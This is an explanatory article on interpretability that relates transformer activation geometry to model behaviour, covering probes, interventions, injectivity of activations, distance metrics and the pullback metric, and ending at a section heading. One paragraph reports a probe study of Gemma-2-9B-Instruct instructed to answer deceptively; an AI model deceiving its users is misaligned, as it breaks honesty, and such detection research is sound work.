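# How activation geometry relates to the distinctions a model makes in its behaviour

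## What activations are, and four senses in which a model tells two inputs apart

A neural network computes its output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers that the next stage takes as input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, call such a list an activation. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes, so the activations for many inputs form a cloud of points. The distances, dimensions and shapes in this cloud can be measured, and together they are called the network's activation geometry. A network also makes distinctions in its behaviour, for example when it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another. The geometry need not match these distinctions, because a network can give the same answer to inputs whose activations are far apart, and a small difference in activations can change its answer. Much of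 the research on this relation concerns large language models, which predict how a text continues. Nearly all of them use an architecture called the transformer.

### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up a vector of d numbers for each token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, d is 768 and the vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard design in which the network adds a second learned vector, which depends only on the token's position, and passes the sum through a stack of layers.

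Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received:

h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

Here "norm" stands for layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. Because each part only adds to its input, one running vector, called the residual stream, passes through all the layers at each position. Studies of activation geometry typically record this vector after one chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual type for text generation, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position depends on the whole prompt.

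After the final layer the network normalises the last vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The product z = U norm(h) contains one score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The readout of a recorded activation is the computation between that activation and the output. For an activation from the final layer, the readout consists of the last normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax. For an activation from layer 5 of a 12-layer model, it also includes the seven layers after it.

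A set of prompts therefore gives a set of points at each layer, and ordinary geometry applies to them. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between activations x and y is √Σₖ(xₖ − yₖ)². How much that distance matters for the output depends on the readout.

### A large difference without effect

Suppose that three inputs produce the final activations A = (0, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (1, 0), and that the network can only answer "yes" or "no". The score for "yes" is twice the first coordinate, the score for "no" is always zero, and there is no normalisation. For a first coordinate x, the softmax gives

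P(yes) = exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + 1).

This is 0.50 for both A and B, which have the same first coordinate, and 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88, for C. B is three times as far from A as C is, but only C gets a different answer. Predicting behaviour from straight-line distance would therefore wrongly suggest that the model distinguishes A from B more than it distinguishes A from C. For this reason, some studies use output-weighted distances, which count a difference only to the extent that it changes the output.

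The unembedding matrices of real models contain directions like the one from A to B. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one, called its singular value. Along a direction with a singular value near zero, even a large change in the activation leaves the logits almost unchanged. In GPT-2, the singular values drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th of 768, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), so roughly a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. Cancedda (2024) named the directions with the smallest 5% of singular values "dark space", a definition restated in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026). He showed that the activation of the beginning-of-text token lies almost entirely in this space.

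*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that in real models this near-null space accounts for a substantial part of the length of the residual stream, and that some directions in it affect the output, unlike in the example. Removing the component of the activation along those directions changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over tokens, much more than removing random components did. The paper attributes the effect to normalisation, which we can add to the example. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns C = (1, 0) into (1.41, 0), which gives a P(yes) of 0.94, and turns (1, 3) into (0.45, 1.34), which gives a P(yes) of 0.71. The second coordinate still has no weight of its own in the score, but normalisation makes the first coordinate smaller when the second is large, so the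 network gives the same answer with less confidence.

### Present, decodable, used and expressed differences

A model can tell two inputs apart in four senses, and a different kind of study establishes each one. The last two columns show how each sense applies to the example without normalisation.

| Difference | Condition | Study | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The two activations are not identical | Record both and compare the numbers | Yes | Yes |
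| Decodable | A separately trained classifier can tell the inputs apart from their activations | Train a probe and score it on new inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Used | Changing the activation along the difference changes the output | Alter the activation during a run | No | Yes |
| Expressed | The model's own answers separate the inputs | Compare answers or their probabilities | No | Yes |

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the input. In the example, a probe with a threshold of 1.5 on the second coordinate separates B from A perfectly, although the output does not depend on that coordinate. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run and letting the remaining layers continue from there. Shifting the activation along a chosen direction is called steering,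 and replacing it with one from another run is called activation patching.

The other three senses all require a present difference. If two inputs have identical activations, a probe gives the same output for both, and there is no difference to add or remove. If these are the final activations at the last position, the answer probabilities are also identical. Two sampled answers can still differ by chance, so a study of expressed differences needs the probabilities or many samples. A difference can be present without being used or expressed, as with A and B.

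Decodability also shows less than it may seem to. In a deterministic model the input constrains all later activations, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, so an activation cannot contain information that was absent from the prompt. A successful probe can show that some of this information has taken an accessible form. Researchers therefore restrict probes to simple functions, usually linear ones, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends this practice as a way to avoid trivial results. High accuracy can still mislead, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions probes that pick up a correlated feature, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and flexible probes that fit noise. Later layers may also never use the property that the probe finds.

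Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested this last possibility with a method called amnesic probing. They removed a property from the activations by repeatedly projecting out the directions that carried it, then compared the resulting change in behaviour with the change from removing the same number of random directions. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the result, probe accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

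A model can also use a difference in activations where a probe hardly detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten objects. The model treats patches of an image as tokens, and an extra "class" token collects information from them. Huang and Chang trained linear probes for the count at every depth. They also copied single activations from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one, and vice versa. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on object patches, yet copying one patch's activation switched the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Probes on the class token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle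 layers, but copying its activation had an effect only in the last layers. With three or four objects, copying often moved the count only part of the way. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention still uses the object patches in the middle layers but has stopped doing so by the end.

A similar mismatch exists inside a single probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. They ranked these directions once by alignment with the probe's weights, and once by how strongly the gap between the "True" and "False" logits responded to them. The top 200 of the two rankings had only 22 directions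 in common. Removing directions that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank, with 12% flipped for the shared directions and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only directions therefore had a weak effect, and the result covers only one model and one task.

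To claim that a network uses some variable, a researcher doing an intervention study has to specify how the activations encode it, in the form of a map between the two. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that arbitrarily powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A claim about use is therefore informative only if the study also limits the map's complexity.

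### Distinct prompts almost surely have distinct activations

Presence is by far the easiest of the four conditions to meet, even though some parts of a transformer can give different inputs the same output. Layer normalisation, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for that vector plus a constant in every entry. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) lists linear maps and attention as further examples. These examples concern arbitrary vectors, but a language model receives only sequences of tokens, and there are finitely many of those up to a given length. A collision occurs only if two of these sequences produce exactly the same activation vector.

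Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer, under three further conditions:

- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes it around each point. Softmax qualifies, as does layer normalisation with a small positive constant in the denominator. So do the smooth functions GELU and SiLU inside the MLP, and all 18 models in the authors' survey use functions of this kind.
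- The starting weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Write r(s; θ) for the final activation at the last token of prompt s under weights θ, and θ_T for the weights after T training steps. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T).

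A map with this property is injective. "Probability one" allows exceptions, but their probability is zero, like that of a dart hitting a line of zero width.

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. (Similarly, a polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere.) The proof therefore only has to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in the last token, one can switch off all the layers, so that the last activation is just the token vector plus the position vector, and choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the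 first mismatch. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the we settings that fail to separate some pair still have zero volume in total, and random starting weights avoid them with probability 1.

Training keeps the weights out of the exceptional set because each gradient step is a real-analytic map on the space of weights and is locally invertible outside a set with no volume. A step therefore cannot flatten a region with volume into one without, so the distribution of the weights still has a density after every step.

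*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to activations at any layer where at least one setting of the weights separates all the prompts. It also notes that the proof assumes exact real numbers and does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. A model can also be built with collisions. If it has the same vector for two tokens, it cannot distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested.

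They also turned the theorem into an algorithm that recovers the prompt. It goes through the positions in order, runs the network on candidate tokens, and keeps the token whose activation matches the recorded one. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small. The method needs the activations at all positions of a layer, and it uses the network itself as the decoder. If there is no limit on the decoder, every difference between prompts is decodable, so "decodable" is a useful term only when it means decodable by a simple probe.

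Another of their experiments resembles the pair A and B. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the ending "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to each. The model always predicted "dog" as the next token, but no two final activations were identical. The differences between the passages were still present in the activations, though the top answer did not express them. They may still affect the text after "dog", because attention can draw on the earlier passage.

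### Noise, readout and precision

A present difference is harder to get in a brain, because the same image shown twice evokes two somewhat different patterns of activity. Each stimulus therefore corresponds to a cloud of responses, and the clouds can overlap. Suppose that A and B were the average responses of such a system, three units apart, with random scatter of standard deviation 3 along the line between them. An observer who divides the line halfway would identify a single response correctly 69% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the observer would make almost no errors. Distance relative to noise limits what any later stage can tell apart, and psychologists measure discrimination in the same units, using a quantity called d-prime.

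A trained network normally repeats the same arithmetic for the same prompt, and chance enters only when a program samples a token from the output probabilities. With no random variation between runs, there is no natural unit for judging whether a gap between two activations is large or small. A tiny gap can decide the answer if the readout amplifies it, while a much larger one can have no effect. The remaining limit inside the network is numerical precision. Von Strauss found different inputs with identical activations after rounding to 4 bits, but none at 8. Raw distance is also a poor guide to what two prompts have in common. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* reports that straight-line distances between prompts generally grow from layer to layer, for random tokens as well as meaningful text, mainly because the activation vectors get longer.

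## Choosing a distance between activations

To measure how far apart two words, numbers or answers are in a model's activations, researchers must first choose which prompts to run, which token and layer to record at, whether to average over prompts, and whether to subtract a mean. Then they choose a formula for the distance. Any of these choices can change which inputs look alike, and the simplest formulas don't account for what the model does with the activations afterwards.

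### From prompts to points

A researcher comparing the words "cup" and "glass" can record activations at the word itself or at the last token of the prompt. The activation at the word doesn't reflect the text that follows it. The activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt, but the model uses it to predict the next token, so it may carry less information about the word. If the prompts end in different tokens, the endings account for part of the distance between their last activations, and giving every prompt the same ending removes this part. Averages over all positions should leave out the beginning-of-text token, because its activation is unlike the others and lies almost entirely in the dark space of the unembedding.

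Activations also change from layer to layer, and there is rarely a good reason to pick one layer in advance. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), for example, compares the word associations of eight instruction-tuned models with the similarity of their activations layer by layer. It also matters whether activations are recorded before or after normalisation, because RMSNorm without its learned scale gives every vector the same length and leaves only differences in direction.

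A single sentence around "cup" adds differences that have nothing to do with cups, so researchers often run the word in many contexts and average the activations. If the contexts add independent scatter with standard deviation σ to each of d coordinates, then two averages over n contexts have an expected squared distance of

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + 2dσ²/n,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages over an unlimited number of contexts. With d = 768, σ = 1 and n = 10, the second term is 154, so two words with identical true averages would still appear about 12 units apart. Every item should therefore have the same number of contexts, or rare words will seem more distant than common ones.

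The model also did not compute the average activation itself, and the readout's output for that average may differ from the average of its outputs. In the previous section's example, the activations A = (0, 0) and C = (1, 0) gave a P(yes) of 0.50 and 0.88, which average to 0.69, but the activation halfway between them gives 0.73. Averaging over the token positions of one prompt adds another problem, because the later layers receive the separate activations and never their average. *Fisher-IRG* (2026), which measures distances by their effect on the output, therefore needs a rule for spreading a change in the average over the individual tokens.

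The last step before computing the distance is mean-centring, which subtracts the average activation over all inputs from each activation. This does not change straight-line distances, but it can change cosines greatly.

### Cosine and Euclidean distance

The main alternative to the Euclidean distance ‖x − y‖ is based on cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance is 1 − cos(x, y), where cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖) and x·y is the sum of the products xₖyₖ. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance and Euclidean distance rank pairs identically, since ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, y)).

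Angles are informative only if the activations point in many directions. Often they do not, and almost any two have a high cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh studied it in 2019 in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) all point in nearly the same direction because they share a large first component. The first two have a cosine of 0.98, and the first and third 0.99. Mean-centring subtracts their average, (10, 0, 0), which removes the shared component. The first two then point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and the first and third are perpendicular.

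A few coordinates can also be much larger than the rest, as Timkey and van Schijndel emphasised in 2021, and mean-centring does not always help. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 across inputs and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 10,000/10,767, or 93%, of the average squared Euclidean distance, and also dominates the centred cosine. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation prevents this, but then all coordinates count equally, including those that have little effect on the later layers.

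In *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, straight-line distances grew with depth even for random tokens and showed little of what the prompts meant, but centred cosine distances revealed differences in topic. A researcher who used only straight-line distances might have concluded that the geometry has little to do with meaning. A distance that separates prompts by topic may still not separate them by the model's answers.

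### Distances that the outputs do not determine

There is a more basic problem with raw distance, which is that two networks can compute exactly the same outputs with different distances between their activations. Suppose that the next step after the activation h is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace h by Qh, and replace W by WQ⁻¹. The result is

(WQ⁻¹)(Qh) = Wh,

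so nothing changes from this point on. The distance between two activations, however, changes from ‖x − y‖ to ‖Q(x − y)‖.

In the example, B = (0, 3) was three times as far from A as C was, although the network gave A and B the same answer. Suppose Q divides the second coordinate by 10. B moves to (0, 0.3), which is now closer to A than C is. The weights that compute the score for "yes" were (2, 0), and multiplying them by Q⁻¹ leaves them unchanged, so every answer is the same as before.

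Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the effect in trained networks. In a small network for handwritten digits, he inserted an invertible map after a hidden layer and its inverse into the final classifier. All predictions stayed the same, and no logit moved by more than about 0.000015, but cosine similarities between activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each activation before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.72. This means that roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed and two were replaced, although Cain describes it as a change in 28% of neighbours. A convolutional network for small photographs gave almost the same overlap. The distortion grew with the map's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest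 stretching factor. At a condition number of 20, the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the images. A pure rotation preserved all cosines.

Theorists have also shown that, conversely, if two models assign identical probabilities to every next token, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. *All or None* (2024) states that this requires both models to use vectors of the same dimension, which must vary enough across inputs and tokens. The result does not extend to models whose probabilities are only nearly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of such models whose activations are highly dissimilar and related by a nonlinear transformation.

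### What limits this freedom in a transformer

Cain's maps worked because a matrix multiplication came directly after the activation. In the residual stream, normalisation comes before the matrix multiplication. Dividing a vector by its length and then rotating it gives the same result as rotating it first, because rotation doesn't change the length. This isn't true of a map that stretches some directions more than others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore replaces arbitrary invertible matrices with orthogonal ones, which only rotate and reflect, when the model contains normalisation layers. The same rotation has to apply at every layer, since all layers share one residual stream. *ARO* (2026) explains that every matrix that writes to the stream must include the rotation, and every matrix that reads from it must include the inverse.

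Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that the neighbouring matrices can absorb both operations, which makes rotations possible again. If the learned scales stay where they are, far fewer changes of coordinates are possible. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), GPT-2 then allows reordering the coordinates but not flipping the signs of individual ones, because flipping only some of the signs would change the mean that the normalisation subtracts. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing coordinates beforehand cannot normally be undone afterwards.

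Rotations, reflections and reorderings preserve every Euclidean distance and every cosine. The invertible-map argument is therefore much weaker for the residual stream of a transformer than for Cain's networks. Distances in the stream can still change in two ways with little or no effect on the outputs. Multiplying everything written to the stream by the same factor changes all distances, but it affects the outputs only through the small constant in the denominator of the normalisation. With layer normalisation, adding the same number to every coordinate of an activation can also change its distance from others without affecting later layers. Subtracting each vector's mean before measuring removes this second kind of difference.

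The choice of coordinates is again fully free where one linear map feeds directly into another. For example, after the final normalisation, one can count the learned scale as part of the activation or as part of the unembedding matrix. This choice changes the distances between activations but not the logits.

Training does not select at random among the networks that compute the same function. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours some choices of Q over others because WQ⁻¹ and W usually differ in size. Raw distances may therefore reflect something systematic about the trained network, but one cannot assume so without checking the readout.

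One remedy is to choose a distance that Q cannot change. Cain recommends whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the distance becomes

√((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)).

Whitened distances don't change when every activation h is replaced by Qh, for any invertible matrix Q, because the covariance Σ becomes QΣQᵀ and the two changes cancel. In Cain's digit network, the variance ranged from about 0.015 in the flattest direction to 36.6 in the widest, so whitening stretched the flattest direction about 50 times more than the widest. If the flattest direction contains only noise, whitening gives that noise as much weight in the distance as any other direction. Whitening also needs many inputs. With d + 1 or fewer, where d is the number of coordinates, it generally puts every pair at exactly the same distance,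 so 500 prompts would be useless for a model with 768 coordinates.

### Weighting by the unembedding

Whitening uses no information about the readout. For final activations, the simplest distance that does is the distance between the logits. If v = x − y, then

‖Uv‖ = √(vᵀ UᵀU v),

where U is the unembedding matrix. An invertible map has no effect here either, because (UQ⁻¹)(Qv) = Uv. In the example, this distance is 0 between A and B and 2 between A and C, so it agrees with the model's answers where Euclidean distance did not.

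Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, adopted this distance because large coordinates with little influence on predictions can dominate the raw distance. They followed the final activation from token to token while a model reasoned through a problem, and measured how far it travelled and how sharply it turned. It tended to travel further and turn less when the reasoning was correct. Together, these measurements separated correct from incorrect reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 on six benchmarks. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.) Jiang and colleagues also used labelled examples to find the directions in which correct and incorrect reasoning differ most, so the result does not show how much the weighting alone helped.

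In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, which is closely related. An inner product defines lengths and angles, and they wanted one that makes perpendicular any concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical number. They estimated it from the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. For a difference v between activations, this amounts to measuring ‖Uv‖ after subtracting the average change over all tokens from each logit's change. The subtraction makes sense because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

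Perpendicular concepts are weak evidence for such a geometry by themselves. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 1/√768, or 0.04, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises this objection to results on categorical and hierarchical concepts, and calls their orthogonality "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces. A study that reports perpendicular concepts needs to compare them with random vectors.

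Before the final layer, weighting by U also fails to account for the remaining layers, which may transform a difference that U alone would ignore. In an arithmetic example, *Beyond the Readout* (2026) divides a 22-dimensional subspace with a causal role in the calculation into 9 dimensions that contain all the overlap with the unembedding vectors of the ten digits, and 13 with no overlap. The geometry of the numbers from 0 to 99 was still present in the 13 dimensions, although weighting by the digits' unembedding vectors gives any difference within them a length of zero. A partial solution is to train a correction for each layer and apply it before the unembedding. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses logits of the form U norm((I + A)h + b), with a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer.

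### Tokens that matter more than others

Even at the final layer, the distance between logits has a weakness, which is that it counts all tokens in the vocabulary equally. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the balance between "cup" and "glass" can change the prediction, while a large change in the logit of an implausible token makes no difference. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares two quantities to show this. If δₜ is the change in the logit of token t and V is the size of the vocabulary, the squared logit distance after subtracting the average change is

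D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δₛ)²,

summed over all pairs of tokens t and s. The change in the prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new probabilities, is for small changes

KL ≈ ½ Σ pₜpₛ (δₜ − δₛ)².

The terms are the same, but each pair is now weighted by the product of its two probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and a KL divergence of about ε²/2. The same changes to two improbable tokens also give D = 2ε², but the KL divergence is close to zero.

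Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families on 1,024 web documents. He took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, replaced each final activation's component along them with its average, and compared the effect with that of equally long changes along random directions. The changes along the smallest singular directions moved the logits less in every model, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much as the random changes did. However, they changed the prediction more in only 47 to 68% of documents. They changed it more relative to the distance the logits moved in 83 to 93%.

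This happens because the two most probable tokens differ along these directions much more than the vocabulary as a whole does. A small singular value means that most tokens' logits barely change, but the logits of the few competing tokens may still change enough to alter the answer. The term "dark space" for such directions is therefore somewhat misleading. Xu also removed directions from the unembedding. In every model, and for each of the three amounts he tried, removing the directions with the smallest singular values increased the prediction error more than removing random ones. Using ‖Uv‖ to decide whether a difference matters can thus lead to the same kind of mistake as using raw distance.

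### The pullback metric

The pullback metric deals with both problems. It includes all the layers after the recorded activation, and it weights tokens by their probability. One can construct it in three steps:

1. Move the activation h by a small amount v. The logits change by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate of change of every logit with respect to every coordinate of h.
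2. Measure how much this changes the output distribution. For a softmax, the KL divergence is approximately ½(Jv)ᵀF(Jv), where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information. This is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts according to its probability p.
3. Combine the two into one matrix, G = JᵀFJ. The length of v is then √(vᵀGv), and the KL divergence is approximately half its square.

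At A in the example, G has a 1 in its upper left corner and zeros elsewhere. The step from A to B has a length of 0, and the step from A to C has a length of 1. The predicted KL divergence for the step from A to C is 0.5 and the exact value is 0.43, so the approximation is decent even though the step is not small. Lengths under the pullback metric depend on the starting point, and the same step would have a length of only 0.65 at C, where the model is more confident.

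The table compares the distances for the three activations. The cosine and whitened distances use the mean and covariance of only these three points, so whitening makes both pairs equally distant.

| Distance | Formula | A to B | A to C | Can an invertible map change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ‖v‖ | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Cosine after mean-centring | 1 − cos(x, y) | 1.88 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Whitened | √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) | 2.45 | 2.45 | No |
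| Unembedding-weighted | ‖Uv‖ | 0 | 2 | No |
| Pullback, measured at A | √(vᵀGv) | 0 | 1 | No |

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed G exactly for layers 3 to 11 of GPT-2 Small, as a basis for steering. Most directions had almost no effect on the output. The eigenvalues of G, which give the squared length of a unit step in each principal direction, fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred of 768. The effective rank, a count of directions that gives little weight to those with small eigenvalues, was 2 to 17% of the dimension, depending on the layer. *FishBack* also reports that G deviates by over 97% from the closest matrix that treats all directions equally. This is largely the same finding, since a matrix with equal eigenvalues in 5% of directions and zeros elsewhere would deviate by 97%.

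An exact calculation for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B required too much computation, so Wang and colleagues used only about 1,000 probable tokens and 50 directions. In the early and middle layers, they found an effective rank below about eight, or 0.2% of each model's 4,096 dimensions. The limit of 50 directions guaranteed a low effective rank, but it didn't require one this low.

These studies compute the metric from next-token probabilities, so it assigns zero length to a difference that affects only later tokens. A model without a built-in set of answers, such as an image encoder, needs an added readout, and *Fisher-IRG* notes that the choice of readout becomes part of the geometry. Using such a distance to study behaviour is also somewhat circular, because the more of the readout it includes, the more closely it will match the model's answers by construction. A high correlation between pullback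 distance and next-token predictions confirms that the approximation works, but it is weak evidence about how the activations are organised. Raw distance matches behaviour less reliably, so a match is more informative.

### Tests of raw distance against the readout

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu tested such a match with a method called Subspace PGA. For each layer, the method measures how well distances between activations align with a subspace of the directions that the unembedding amplifies most. It then does the same for random subspaces of equal size. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the alignment with the unembedding's subspace exceeds the average for the random subspaces.

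In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, the highest z-score of any layer was between 9 and 24. The raw geometry is therefore clearly related to the readout, although a z-score measures how unlikely the alignment is to arise by chance, not how strong it is. During training, models with activations of at most 1,024 dimensions gradually lost the alignment in their late layers, even as their predictions continued to improve, while models with at least 2,048 dimensions kept it. Xu traced the loss to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those that the unembedding amplifies. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so the smaller models still had the structure, but the dominant directions had masked it in the raw distances.

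Xu later rewrote the preprint around his experiments with the smallest singular directions, and those experiments also affect how to interpret the earlier result. Subspace PGA defines the readout by the directions with the largest singular values, so it tests whether distances follow large changes in the logits. It can miss the small differences that decide between two likely tokens.

Another study suggests that the raw and output-weighted geometries could differ more in larger models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) separates the part of the residual stream involved in the next prediction from the rest. The effective rank of the predictive part depended on the prompts but stayed roughly stable as models grew, and the additional dimensions went to the rest. This is compatible with Xu's result, because a narrow subspace can still align with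 distances better than random subspaces do. But if most of the new dimensions have little to do with the next token, raw distances may include more differences that do not appear in the next prediction.

The model's output can also change unevenly along a straight line between two activations. Janiak and colleagues (2024) moved activations gradually from their value for one prompt to their value for another, and the output often stayed nearly the same over a long stretch and then changed abruptly. They called the areas with little change stable regions, and found that these became more sharply defined in larger models and with more training. Two activations in the same region can therefore be farther apart than two on either side of a boundary, yet lead to more similar predictions.

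Stable regions are also a problem for the pullback metric, because it measures the effect of a small step from one point. Suppose the score for "yes" is 20(x − 0.5) and the score for "no" is zero. P(yes) is below 0.0001 at x = 0 and above 0.9999 at x = 1, with nearly all of the change close to x = 0.5. The pullback metric at x = 0 predicts a KL divergence of 0.009 for the full step, but the true value is about 10. Detecting the boundary requires running the model at points in between or comparing the outputs at both ends.

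### Features of the activations or of the model

Given the gap between activations and how a model uses them, some interpretability researchers argue that studying one layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations rather than features of the model. By features of the model, they mean the quantities its computation depends on. Their examples mostly concern sparse autoencoders, but the argument also applies to distances.

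In one example, the inputs are pairs of numbers (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, while the network treats x and y as unrelated. The activations will also lie on a curve, and a researcher might take its shape for something the network has learned, although it comes entirely from the data. In another example, a network computes x² from the combined output of ten neurons. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, yet all ten dimensions contribute to the distances between activations. A researcher could find that direction from the output weights in this small network, but in a large model, thousands of such calculations may share the same neurons, and the weights no longer make the relevant directions obvious.

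Suppose a model's activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. A sparse autoencoder uses as few features as possible for each input, so it will tend to learn one feature for each of the four combinations. But the model's later layers may use colour and shape separately. The four points look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from their geometry whether the model uses the four combinations or the two separate properties.

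Other researchers accept most of these examples but think the conclusion goes too far. In their view, a layer's activations are a reasonable place to start because they contain everything the rest of the network receives from that layer. They add that knowing a model represents "red square" can be useful even if the model processes colour and shape separately, since the aim is to describe its concepts in terms people understand. Those who defend the conclusion reply that the raw coordinates also contain all the information, yet nobody considers them an explanation. They think that if researchers need to look at the later layers to find the right description, the activations were not enough.

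The disagreement narrows once methods take the later layers into account. For the network that computes x², one commenter pointed out that the gradients of the output with respect to the activations immediately identify the relevant direction. The pullback metric can ignore the other nine dimensions because it uses the same kind of gradients. Another proposal is to test features by steering, which can reveal when a feature comes only from the data. Steering is less able to show that a feature is exactly the one the model uses, because changing a direction close to the right one would also affect the output.

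## Estimating how many dimensions the activations use

Fewer than 4,096 numbers could describe where an activation with 4,096 coordinates lies, because a model's activations hardly vary along some directions from prompt to prompt and vary along others only together. Researchers have two ways to estimate how many numbers are needed. Linear methods count the straight directions along which the activations vary. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set that may be curved.

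### Counting linear directions

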